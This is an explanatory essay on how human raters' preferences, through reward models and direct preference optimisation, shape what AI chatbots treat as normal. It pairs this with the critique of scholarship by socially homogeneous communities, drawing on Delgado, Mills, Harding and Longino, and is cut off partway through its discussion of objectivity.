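# Whose Standpoint Sets an AI System's Sense of Normal? The Critique of Dominant Scholarship Applied to Human Raters

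## How human ratings teach a model what is normal

Large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from an enormous amount of text. Developers then pay raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) to compare a model's outputs, and train the model to produce outputs like the ones the raters preferred. The raters' choices affect how a chatbot writes, what it declines to do, and what it treats as polite, harmful or ordinary.

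Critics of dominant scholarship, including those who study whiteness as an unmarked norm, argue that university research by a socially homogeneous community reflects that community's position but is treated as neutral. The same may be true of the human ratings used to train AI models, depending partly on how the training works.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is it normal to live with your parents at thirty?" Response A starts by saying that many adults do. It lists reasons such as saving money, looking after relatives or liking the company, and closes with a tip about sharing the bills. Response B is just as friendly. It first reassures the user that there is nothing to be ashamed of, then discusses the price of housing, and ends with a plan for moving out within a year. Every sentence in both may be true, but A presents the arrangement as ordinary, while B presents it as a problem to fix.

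### From a comparison to a trained model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to imitate them. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers want this stage because many qualities, such as politeness and tone, have no single correct answer for a model to copy, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

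A model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so the same question can produce different responses. The developer generates two or more responses and shows them to a rater, who picks the one they prefer. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. *Preference Data* (Lambert, 2026) describes scales of five or eight steps, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, though developers often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

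Lambert adds that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen. If both candidates had treated living with one's parents as a problem rather than as normal, the rater could have picked the kinder one, and nothing like A would have entered the preference data.

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. Where the researchers could check, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had released all of its human preference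 data together with the methods of collecting it.

The developer now has a large number of separate choices and needs one signal to train on. The usual tool is a reward model, a second network that takes a question and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

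Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Suppose that 80% of the choices go to A. Then 1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)) equals 1/0.8, or 1.25, so exp(−(r_A − r_B)) is 0.25 and the gap between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split would give a gap of zero. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only the gap. Scores of 0 and 1.39 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 100 and 101.39. A score therefore reflects how often these raters preferred a response to the alternatives, not how normal it is. The 20% of choices that went to B affect the scores only by making the gap somewhat smaller.

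In practice, a reward model can be trained without a hundred votes on this one question, because it scores responses using features of their text. Training adjusts the weight of each feature until the scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. A rater's choice between A and B therefore also shifts the scores of similar responses, such as those to a question about sharing a house with a married brother.

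In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, less a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on earlier work to give the solution to this trade-off. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to produce A and B equally often and β is 1, the gap of ln 4 makes A four times as likely as B, the same split as among the raters. If β is 0.5, A becomes sixteen times as likely, and B falls to about 6% of the two. Real training only approximates this, but a low β can still turn a majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the model. The designers (the developer's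 staff who write the raters' instructions, choose the raters and decide how to combine their answers) also set β.

Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. It scores each response by how much more likely that response has become since training began, then puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. It uses the result to adjust the language model directly, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

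### What people mean by "normal"

A rater choosing between A and B needs some view, however hasty, on whether living with one's parents at thirty is normal. A judgement of normality usually combines how common something is with how good people think it is, so knowing how many people live with their parents at thirty does not quite settle the question.

The evidence for this comes from Bear and Knobe's *Normality* (2017). They recruited 92 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to guess the average amount, another third to give the ideal amount, and the rest to give the normal amount. Some of the mean answers were as follows.

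| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV watched per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Calls to parents per month | 6.04 | 6.00 | 5.23 |

The normal amount of television was about an hour below the supposed average, in the direction of the ideal. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities (70%), compared with the third expected by chance. When Bear and Knobe used the average and the ideal together, both helped predict the normal amount (on a logarithmic scale), with a weight of 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. The last two rows of the table are among the exceptions. Doctors' lateness seems to count as normal however much people dislike it, and the normal number of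 calls to one's parents fell below both the average and the ideal.

No single row is strong evidence, since only about thirty people answered each version. Bear and Knobe had also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. The survey could not show that ideals cause judgements of normality, so they ran an experiment with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Each of 302 participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, with a letter grade for how good each was for hunting. The researchers independently varied the average length and the length that earned the best grade. Participants then moved a slider to show a normal stagnar or, in a control group, an average one.

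Both the average length (weight 0.23) and the best length (0.32) influenced the length people showed as normal. In the control group, the best length did not have this effect and, if anything, shifted answers slightly the other way, so participants had not simply misremembered the statistics. Their idea of a normal stagnar was partly an idea of a good one. Together, the average and best lengths explained only 15% of the variation in the answers, so much of it may come from other factors, including inattention.

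In the running example, two raters could therefore disagree for two reasons. They may come from places that differ widely in how many thirty-year-olds live with their parents. Or they may agree on how many do but differ over what a good adult life looks like. A recorded choice of B looks the same in either case.

Raters may also favour conventional responses when the subject is not normality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined a public dataset in which raters had scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured how predictable each response was using two models that had only been pretrained. The more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated weight on predictability of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model.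 Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people's well-known preference for what is familiar and easy to process. That is plausible, but the more predictable of two equally correct responses may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to rate it as more helpful.

If a tilt towards predictable text enters the reward, whatever its cause, training will strengthen the model's existing preferences among responses of equal merit. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this tilt, and that the tilt persists as the preference data grow. In the paper's own experiments, which concern supervised fine-tuning, some models came out more varied than their target, which is a reason not to assume that all training narrows a model's range.

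Trained models blend the average and the ideal in something like the way people do. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models for the average value, the ideal value and a single sample for each of 500 concepts, such as hours of television. The samples overwhelmingly shifted from the average towards the ideal, and the shift was greater in larger models and in those trained on feedback or instructions. The models' ideals often clashed with human ones. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that they could only coarsely separate the influence of pretraining from that of later training, so their results don't show that raters caused the whole effect.

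### The unmarked default

Some notions of the normal are hard to notice because nobody states them. An unmarked default is a group's way of speaking or living that goes unlabeled while others are named as exceptions. Everybody has an accent, but people say that a speaker "has an accent" when it differs from the one they expect on the news. People call a married couple with two children a family, but they call other households single-parent, blended or extended families. Advice to look people in the eye and use their first names often appears as advice on how to be polite, with no mention of the places where both would be rude to an older person.

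Asking whether it is normal to live with your parents at thirty already implies that living apart from them is the default, and few people ask whether living apart is normal. English speakers also describe someone as "still" living at home, which implies that they should have left by now. Response B contains no hostile words, but it relies on the same default.

A default need not be a mistake. It may reflect what is most common in a given place, and conversation would be very tedious if speakers labelled everything. But people can apply a default from one place in another where it fits badly, with no label to alert the reader. Bear and Knobe's work suggests that ideals also help to form defaults. In another of their studies, participants rated a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories as a better example of a grandmother than one who loves her grandchildren but is occasionally grumpy,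 although the grumpy one scored higher for being average.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines a model's default as its expected score on a chosen trait across all the responses it might give to a prompt. If the trait is treating the arrangement as a problem, a response scores 1 if it does so and 0 if it does not. If 70% of responses to the question resemble B, the model's default on this question is 0.7. Estimating the default takes many responses, because a single one reveals little about it.

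Defaults can also arise without anyone choosing them. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, probably because more than 96% of its training prompts were in English.

### Where somebody's position can enter

Social position means a person's place in society by race, class, gender, nationality, religion and the like, whether or not they have reflected on it. It can enter the process in at least six places, and the raters are only one of them.

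- Pretraining text. Some people write and publish far more than others. If most of the advice columns in the text treat moving out as part of growing up, the model will lean towards B before any rater sees a response. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* conjectures that power shapes knowledge and that knowledge in turn shapes the training text, though this is a conjecture and no more.
- Candidate responses. Raters can choose only among the responses that the model produced, and only for the questions that somebody put to it. For InstructGPT those questions came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and the waitlist from which OpenAI selected them had begun with its own employees.
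- Instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', because they wrote the guidance and answered questions about hard cases. They had told raters to reward humility about what one can know. They suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much, even over what happens to a pumpkin when someone fires a cannonball at it.
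- Raters. Instructions leave gaps, and raters fill them with their own sense of what is common and what is good.
- Aggregation. Somebody decides which rule turns many answers into one training signal. Counting every choice equally is one rule. Ouyang and colleagues suggest another for text that particularly affects a minority group, which is to give more weight to raters from that group.
- Written principles. In AI feedback a model makes the comparison in place of a human rater, often by applying principles that somebody wrote. A principle about respecting different family arrangements would favour A, and one about encouraging independence might favour B. Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

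A user who receives response B cannot tell which of these produced it. The critique of dominant scholarship focuses on the people who make the judgements, and here the obvious candidates are the raters. But they follow other people's instructions and rate text that a model wrote, and other people decide how to use their answers. When a chatbot treats living with one's parents at thirty as a problem to fix, how much of that comes from its raters' social position, and would different raters have taught it otherwise?

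## The critique of scholarship produced by a homogeneous community

Long before anyone trained a chatbot, scholars were arguing about how far research reflects the part of society that nearly all its writers, editors and reviewers come from, and whether anybody in the field would notice. The best-developed version of this critique concerns white scholars in the United States and comes from two overlapping bodies of work, whiteness studies and critical race theory. Whiteness studies examines how white people's position in society came to serve as a norm. Critical race theory is a movement that began among American law professors in the 1970s and 1980s.

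### Whiteness as an unmarked norm

W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American sociologist and historian, made this critique early. In "The Souls of White Folk", an essay in *Darkwater* (1920), he described personal whiteness as a very recent idea and said he saw white Americans from an unusual vantage point, as a native of their language and thought. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), he criticized historians' accounts of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when formerly enslaved men voted and held office in the South. The leading historians of his day described it as a disaster caused by giving the vote to people unfit to use it. Du Bois argued that these historians had assumed Black inferiority from the start and disregarded the testimony of Black witnesses. Most historians now accept much of his account. The earlier scholarship on Reconstruction remains one of the clearest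 cases of a homogeneous profession getting its findings wrong, rather than just neglecting a topic.

Later writers on whiteness mostly looked for something less blatant. Richard Dyer, a British film scholar, argued in *White* (1997) that white people speak of others as having a race and of themselves as simply people. In one of his examples, film-makers developed their lighting and film stock with white faces as the test case, so a darker face became a "problem" that required special technique.

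For *White Women, Race Matters* (1993), the sociologist Ruth Frankenberg interviewed 30 white women in California about their lives. She concluded that whiteness was an advantage, a standpoint from which to view other people, and a set of customs that usually went unnamed. Some of the women found it hard to say that they had a culture at all. In a 2001 essay, Frankenberg qualified her account, calling unmarked whiteness a mirage because whiteness had never been invisible to people who were not white.

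These books explain how a norm can escape notice. They do not show that it affects research, which takes evidence about scholars at work.

### Delgado's citation circle

When Richard Delgado began teaching law in the mid-1970s, senior colleagues advised him to establish himself in a mainstream field and avoid civil rights, which he did until he had tenure. *The Imperial Scholar* (Delgado, 1984) recounts that when he turned to the subject, he asked a research assistant to list the twenty or so leading articles on civil rights law, using ordinary criteria such as frequent citation and publication in a major law review. Every author on the list was a white man. So were the authors those articles cited, although well over a hundred Black, Hispanic and Native American professors taught at American law schools, and many of them wrote about discrimination.

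Delgado and his assistant drew an informal chart of who cited whom. It showed about a dozen men who praised, criticised and extended one another's ideas. They also relied on one another for facts. A white professor showed Delgado a draft article about the equal respect owed to every person. The draft cited Frank Michelman, a white legal theorist, for the claim that unequal treatment can leave someone with a withered self-concept. It did not cite Kenneth Clark, a Black psychologist who had written books on the subject. The professor explained that Michelman's statement was "so elegant", but he agreed to add Clark.

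Delgado thinks it matters when members of one group write the scholarship about another group's rights, because the writers may lack information, want different things, or stop short of remedies that would disadvantage their own group. His best example is affirmative action. Minority scholars often defended it as repair for past wrongs, while the inner circle usually defended it as useful to society or as a fairer distribution of wealth. Both of the inner circle's arguments concern the future, so its members could pass over lynching and segregated schools without writing anything false. An argument from usefulness, even if correct, also makes the policy something the majority may withdraw once it stops being useful.

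Delgado's footnotes name two white authors who did argue from past wrongs, including one on his list of leading scholars. A scholar's social position may therefore have made that argument less likely, but it did not rule it out.

Delgado responds to the possibility that the neglected articles were simply worse by arguing that minority professors' work was not neglected in other fields. In labour law, for example, 34 law review articles had cited a single paper by William Gould. This is a fair answer to doubts about the authors' general ability, but it does not establish the quality of their work on civil rights. Delgado admits that his survey was not a scientific study. About ten years later, in *The Imperial Scholar Revisited*, he reported that a younger generation of white authors was neglecting minority writers in much the same way.

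The circle's habits could affect people outside universities, because judges read law reviews. In *Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court case on racial preferences in university admissions, one footnote cited ten law review articles, all by white men. Delgado quotes another law professor, Charles Lawrence, to explain why insiders would miss the problem. Lawrence wrote that when virtually a whole community of thinkers shares a privileged position, its distorted perceptions are "mutually confirming and appear undistorted".

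### From membership to method

Other critics directed the charge at research methods. In "Coloring Epistemologies" (1997), the education researchers James Scheurich and Michelle Young argued that all the accepted epistemologies (accounts of what counts as knowledge and how people get it), from positivism to postmodernism, grew out of the history of one racial group and suit that group's experience best. In their view, even a researcher with no racist attitudes can use a racially biased epistemology. Their argument is so broad that it is hard to test. A good test would need a case in which the accepted method gives a wrong answer and a neglected one gives the right answer.

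*White Logic, White Methods* (2008) is a collection edited by the sociologists Tukufu Zuberi and Eduardo Bonilla-Silva. In it, Zuberi objects to how researchers put race into a statistical model beside schooling and income, then report "the effect of race". Suppose that Black workers in a town earn $10,000 a year less than white workers on average, and that the gap shrinks to $3,000 between workers with equal schooling. A researcher might report $3,000 as the effect of race. But if the town's segregated schools caused the difference in schooling, discrimination may account for the whole $10,000. The answer depends on whether the researcher chooses to hold schooling fixed. The phrase "effect of race" also encourages readers to look for a cause in Black workers themselves, when the cause may be how others treat them.

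The philosopher Charles Mills gave a more general account in "White Ignorance" (2007). He used the term for false belief, or a lack of true belief, that racism or racial domination has helped to cause. Two people may both be unaware of a massacre, one because no record survives and the other because the town's schoolbooks left it out to protect the town's good name. If the motive was racial, the second person's ignorance fits Mills's definition. He stressed that the ignorant person need not be prejudiced, that not all white people share this ignorance, and that other people can have it too. It spreads through the concepts people use, what a society remembers and whose testimony it believes. Because the definition depends on what caused the ignorance, a critic who alleges white ignorance has to show how the ignorance arose.

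### Four premises and a remedy

These writers disagree about a good deal, and none of them sets the argument out quite like this, but their shared case has four premises:

1. Homogeneity. Most members of a scholarly community share a social position.
2. Influence. That position affects the judgements they make in their work.
3. Passing as neutral. The work carries those judgements, but readers treat it as nobody's view in particular.
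4. Failure of internal checks. Editors, reviewers and critics miss this because they share the position.

The remedy is to widen the membership.

The argument's scope depends on what "judgements" covers. Suppose nearly all of a country's family researchers left home at eighteen and now study adults who live with their parents.

- On a weak reading, the researchers' position affects their topics and omissions. They publish a great deal on why young adults move back home, and almost nothing on families who share a house by choice. Everything they publish may be correct.
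- On a middle reading, it affects framing and standards of proof. They file the subject under "delayed independence", and reviewers ask for more evidence when a paper finds that such households do well than when it finds that they do badly.
- On a strong reading, it affects the content of findings. They conclude that living with one's parents at thirty makes people unhappy, when it does not.

Delgado's evidence mostly supports the weak and middle readings, and Du Bois's history supports the strong one. Critics sometimes switch between these readings without saying so. A list of missing topics, however long, does not show that any published result is false.

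The strong reading depends mostly on the fourth premise. Scientists know that individuals are partial, and they rely on criticism by others to correct for it. If reviewers can catch a slant that they share, homogeneity need not harm a field's findings much. It could still leave gaps in the research, because reviewers can only correct papers that someone has written.

Even if all four premises are true, the remedy does not follow automatically. It works only if newcomers judge differently from existing members and existing members act on what the newcomers say. A field that admits newcomers only after they have learned to write like everyone else will change little besides its membership. Other remedies might also work, such as hiding results from reviewers or asking opponents to agree on a test in advance.

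### Who publishes, and whose objectivity others question

The fullest count comes from psychology. In *Racial Inequality in Psychological Research*, Roberts, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues (2020) searched more than 26,000 empirical articles published between 1974 and 2018 in leading journals of cognitive, developmental and social psychology. Few highlighted race. Such articles became more common in developmental and social psychology but remained almost absent from cognitive psychology. White editors handled most of the articles, and fewer articles about race were published under them than under editors of colour. White authors wrote many of the articles that highlighted race, and their studies had fewer participants of colour. Roberts told the Association for Psychological Science that he and his co-authors were not accusing anyone of bad intentions.

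This is good evidence of homogeneity and some evidence for the weak reading. The link with editors is only a correlation. The United States became more diverse over those decades, which could have increased both the number of editors of colour and the number of articles about race. Not every omission is a fault, either. An experiment on how the eye detects edges may not need to mention race, but a study of how parents discipline their children probably should.

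Torrez, Dupree and Kraus (2024), in *Objectivity Interrogation of Racial Scholarship in Psychology and Management*, asked how other academics treat scholars of colour who study race. Torrez interviewed 31 scholars of colour and 20 white scholars, more than half of them graduate students. Of the scholars of colour, 87% said someone had questioned their objectivity at least once. More than three-quarters said others had suggested that an ideology or a personal stake drove their work, and over half said others had challenged their methods.

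Some of these challenges closely fit the middle reading. Interviewees said that colleagues expected a white control group even in studies only about minority experience. Reviewers asked them how far their results would generalise, but did not ask this of researchers whose participants were mostly white. Whether it is fair to expect a control group depends on the study, because a claim that two groups differ needs a comparison but a description of one group does not.

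White interviewees recalled far fewer challenges, and some thought that being white made them seem more detached. The scholars of colour also reported an easier time presenting work on other subjects, which is a useful comparison because the speaker stays the same. But Torrez recruited partly through her own professional networks, and nobody independently judged whether the criticism was deserved. Delgado had also formed nearly the opposite impression of social science in 1984, when he wrote that minority scholars who studied their own communities were almost presumed to be experts.

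Many interviewees said that they softened their language to avoid trouble. Torrez and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of 1,688 articles on race, using software that counts words by category. Lead authors of colour used slightly fewer words about power than white lead authors (3.04 per hundred words against 3.42) and slightly more positive words (2.53 against 2.16). In an abstract of average length, each difference is little more than half a word.

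The results only partly fit the explanation that authors of colour tone down their language for white readers. If they did, the gap in power words should have been larger in general journals than in journals devoted to race or culture, but the researchers found no reliable difference. Negative words did follow the expected pattern. Authors of colour used 1.83 per hundred words in general journals and 2.57 in the specialist ones, while white authors used about the same number in both. Authors may also have chosen different topics for different journals, which would change their vocabulary without any self-censorship.

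### The same argument about politics

The four premises are not restricted to race. In "Political diversity will improve social psychological science" (2015), José Duarte, Jarret Crawford and four other researchers made a very similar argument on behalf of conservatives. They wrote that by the mid-2000s, Democrats outnumbered Republicans in American psychology by more than ten to one. They argued that liberal assumptions had entered some of the field's questions and measures, and that few people challenged these assumptions because reviewers shared them. They proposed recruiting more non-liberals.

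Duarte and his co-authors gave the example of a questionnaire that measured "denial of environmental realities". Respondents scored higher on denial if they doubted that present trends would soon lead to a major environmental catastrophe. Calling this doubt denial treats a vague prediction as a known fact. This is another case of the middle reading, with a different group supplying the default. Duarte and his co-authors limited their criticism mainly to politically sensitive topics and accepted that much of social psychology was unaffected.

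Anyone who accepts this form of argument for race therefore needs a reason to reject it for politics, and vice versa. Unlike race, political opinions can respond to evidence, so a field's members may come to agree because they have learned something. A reply in Contexts, a sociology magazine, makes a related point against the claim that discrimination explains why professors have become more liberal. The proportion of Republicans who believed in human-caused climate change fell from 53% in 2001 to 43% in 2016 while the evidence for it grew, so part of the widening gap came from movement on the right. But a researcher's opinion about immigration bears much more directly on a study of immigration than their race does, so the influence of politics should be easier to detect than that of race.

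Experiments have detected political bias in how reviewers judge research. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists, in versions that differed only in the conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers ranked the manuscript higher when it reported that the activists had greater well-being. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated a fictitious study's design as better when its conclusion favoured left-liberal views. Each reviewer saw a randomly chosen version, so the conclusion itself must have affected the ratings.

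Borjas and Breznau asked whether researchers' opinions also affect their results. They used an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, received the same survey data and were all asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

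The average estimate was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. These differences are small, but the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. They traced about two-thirds of this gap to combinations of five modelling choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals.

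The team that ran the original experiment found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, but its main analysis held the modelling choices fixed. Borjas and Breznau objected that a researcher's opinions would affect the results through those choices, so holding them fixed would hide the effect. Zuberi's complaint about schooling follows the same logic.

Their own result is now in serious doubt. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of the disciplines had effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams, all contrary to the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. An essay on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that the critics found no significant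 effect in 81 of the 84 models they tried. The link appeared only after adjustment for discipline, and Borjas and Breznau had not explained why adjusting should reveal it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, noting that they had acknowledged the limits of a small sample. But only nine of the 71 teams had opposed immigration, and the result is not secure because it depends on how one codes four teams. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, presented the study as showing that ideology predicted researchers' conclusions, but the evidence no longer supports so firm a claim.

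The experiment's evidence on internal checks partly contradicts the critique. Other participants rated each team's models without knowing who had designed them or what results they gave. On a standardised scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Pro-immigration teams outnumbered anti-immigration teams by 31 to nine, so reviewers who favoured the majority view should have produced a different order. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the reviewers may simply have liked conventional models. But in the two earlier experiments, the reviewers who showed bias had seen the conclusions. Reviewers who share an opinion may still be able to check one another's work if they don't know the results.

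### Objections and replies

Some critics dismiss the whole line of argument as a genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Zuberi emphasises that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists. That history does not make a correctly calculated correlation any less valid today. Concluding that a claim is false because white scholars made it would be an equally bad argument.

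The origins of scholarship can still be evidence about its reliability. An auditor who learns that the owner's cousins checked all of a company's accounts has not found an error, but has a good reason to look for one. After looking, the auditor should judge the accounts by what they contain. The critique is likewise a good reason to check scholarship but a poor substitute for checking it. Zuberi's objection to "the effect of race" does not replace checking, because a statistician can assess it without knowing anything about Galton or Zuberi.

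Randall Kennedy, a Black law professor at Harvard, wrote the best-known answer to Delgado. *Racial Critiques of Legal Academia* (1989, republished in 2020) separates the claim that legal academics wrongly ignore or undervalue minority scholars' work from the claim that racial oppression gives minority scholars a distinctive perspective, which shows in their work in valuable ways. Kennedy examined three leading critics, including Delgado, and concluded that they had not made a persuasive case for either claim. He also rejected the ideas that white academics have less intellectual standing to discuss race relations law and that minority status should count as a credential when others judge a scholar's work. In 2020 he said he stood by his key arguments.

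Delgado's citation chart shows that the inner circle ignored minority scholars, but not that it was wrong to do so. Showing that would require reading the neglected articles and arguing that they deserved better. The dispute itself also raises a difficulty for the claim about perspective, since Kennedy and Delgado are both minority scholars and they disagree. Defenders can reasonably reply that the claim concerns groups, whose average views may differ even though individuals vary widely. But then a law school cannot count on any one hire to bring a particular perspective.

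Another Harvard professor, Duncan Kennedy, who is white, took the critics' side in *A Cultural Pluralist Case for Affirmative Action in Legal Academia* (1990). He conceded that radicals tend to sentimentalise victims of oppression and to exaggerate the role of present-day racism relative to past racism and economic causes. But he rejected the principle that a scholar's background is irrelevant to the value of the work. He argued that judging legal scholarship without regard to culture or ideology leaves out what is most important in it. His argument is more convincing for constitutional law, where a good article has to weigh competing values, than for calculating an average.

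Duncan Kennedy also argued that law schools should hire more minority scholars because law schools have political power, and in a democracy people should be represented in the institutions that have power over them. If he is right, such hiring could be justified as a matter of fairness even if scholars' social position had no effect on their judgements. In that case, nobody should expect it to make the research more accurate.

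Part of the reaction to Randall Kennedy concerned his loyalties more than his reasoning. Derrick Bell, another of the three critics he had examined, asked in *The Strange Career of Randall Kennedy* (*New Politics*, 1998) why Kennedy had volunteered as an objective moderator when white policymakers would welcome his concessions as arguments against reform. Kennedy had anticipated this, and discussed in his article the fear that opponents of racial justice would use it. Bell may have been right about the politics, but whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on how other people use it.

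The labour historian Eric Arnesen criticised the central concept in "Whiteness and the Historians' Imagination" (2001), arguing that historians used "whiteness" for so many different things that it no longer explained any of them. He disputed the popular claim that Irish immigrants to the United States "became white" during the nineteenth century. American law had restricted naturalisation to "free white persons" since 1790, and Irish immigrants, though treated with contempt, became citizens and voted. Arnesen found little evidence that their neighbours had thought of them as anything but white. Other historians, including James Barrett, replied in the same journal that the concept had still helped them to understand white workers' attitudes to race.

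Arnesen's complaint is strong against authors who treat whiteness as a force that acts on its own. It is weaker against the four premises, which refer to particular people's social positions and judgements. Someone who blames "whiteness" for a flaw in a study should be able to replace the word with something others can check, such as who reviewed the study or which group the researchers treated as the standard of comparison.

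Another objection is that the critique undermines itself, because if social position affects scholars' judgements, it affects the critics' judgements too. Someone who holds that all knowledge merely expresses the knower's social position has no good answer, since that claim would also merely express a position. Mills did not hold this view. He pointed out that calling something ignorance implies that there is knowledge to contrast it with. His argument needs only the claim that people in a given position are more likely to make certain errors, and that people in other positions are more likely to notice them. Standpoint theorists go further, and argue that critical reflection on a marginalised position can make research more objective.

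The modest claim that shared assumptions are hard to see from the inside applies to everyone, including Delgado. He urged minority scholars to challenge the inner circle's work, but he also asked the white liberals who dominated civil rights scholarship to move to other subjects and leave the field to minority writers. If the claim is right, the new writers would also need critics who did not share their assumptions, and some of the people best placed to criticize them would be those he had asked to leave.

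## Objectivity, social position and standpoint

People who say that a homogeneous field is "not objective" may mean that its findings are false, that its reviewers apply the rules unevenly, or that its members share an assumption none of them has examined. Each complaint relies on a different idea of objectivity, and a change that addresses one may not address the others.

### Four kinds of objectivity

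The most ambitious kind of objectivity is the "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's name for a conception of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes how he thinks people arrive at it. They first realise that things around them cause their perceptions, and then that these things also affect one another and exist when nobody is looking, so their true nature may not resemble how they appear. Finally, they try to describe that nature without using any perspective. For example, a day in Durham, in the north of England, may feel hot to a local and cold to a visitor from Mexico, but both can accept that it is 21°C.

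This view leaves out a great deal, including colours, but it could include the number of thirty-year-olds who live with their parents. Whether living with one's parents at thirty is normal, however, is partly a question of what is good, and philosophers disagree about whether anything is good from no perspective. The ideal can be used to correct a judge who has the numbers wrong, but it is much less useful for resolving a disagreement about values.

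On a more modest view, a result is objective if it comes from a fair procedure, one that would give the same answer whoever carried it out. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call one version of this "mechanical objectivity", the effort to replace personal discretion with routine. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the Nixon administration, which tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would not depend on political bargaining. Such a rule stops officials from giving their favourites more than their share, but it still reflects the values of whoever wrote it. A consumer price index rests on the debatable assumption that people are better off with the basket of goods they prefer.

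Both ideals have trouble with assumptions everybody shares. The philosopher Sandra Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains why repeating an experiment does not solve this. When different people repeat it, values on which they differ tend to produce differences in their results, and science is fairly good at removing those. Values they all hold produce no such differences. If ten researchers who left home at eighteen all classify the same interviews under "delayed independence", the category may still be a poor one, because their agreement shows only that they applied it consistently.

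Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires inquirers to examine themselves as critically as they examine their subject, and to look for the social causes of their own beliefs. She extends this scrutiny to the choice of problems and concepts, which the usual methods for testing hypotheses do not examine. She also recommends starting research from the lives of marginalised people. Her example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who pointed out that women did most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which freed men in ruling groups for abstract work. Those men could see the care as part of nature. Someone who starts from the women's lives will ask who assigned the work and what the economy gains from it. Harding insists that marginal lives provide the questions, not the answers, which may be found by studying the people who make policy.

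A fourth account makes objectivity a property of communities. Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), argues that data alone never settle which theory they support. Researchers need background assumptions, for example, to get from an observed correlation to a proposed cause. Individuals can't reliably check assumptions they don't know they are making. In her view, criticism by people who make different assumptions keeps these assumptions from being arbitrary, so a lone scholar, however honest, can't be objective in this sense.

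### Longino's four conditions

Not every argument among colleagues will do. Longino requires a community to meet four conditions, to which Rolin (2021) gives the names that Longino used in her later book *The Fate of Knowledge*:

1. Publicly recognised venues. Members have places, such as journals and conferences, in which to criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Uptake of criticism. The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to critical discussion.
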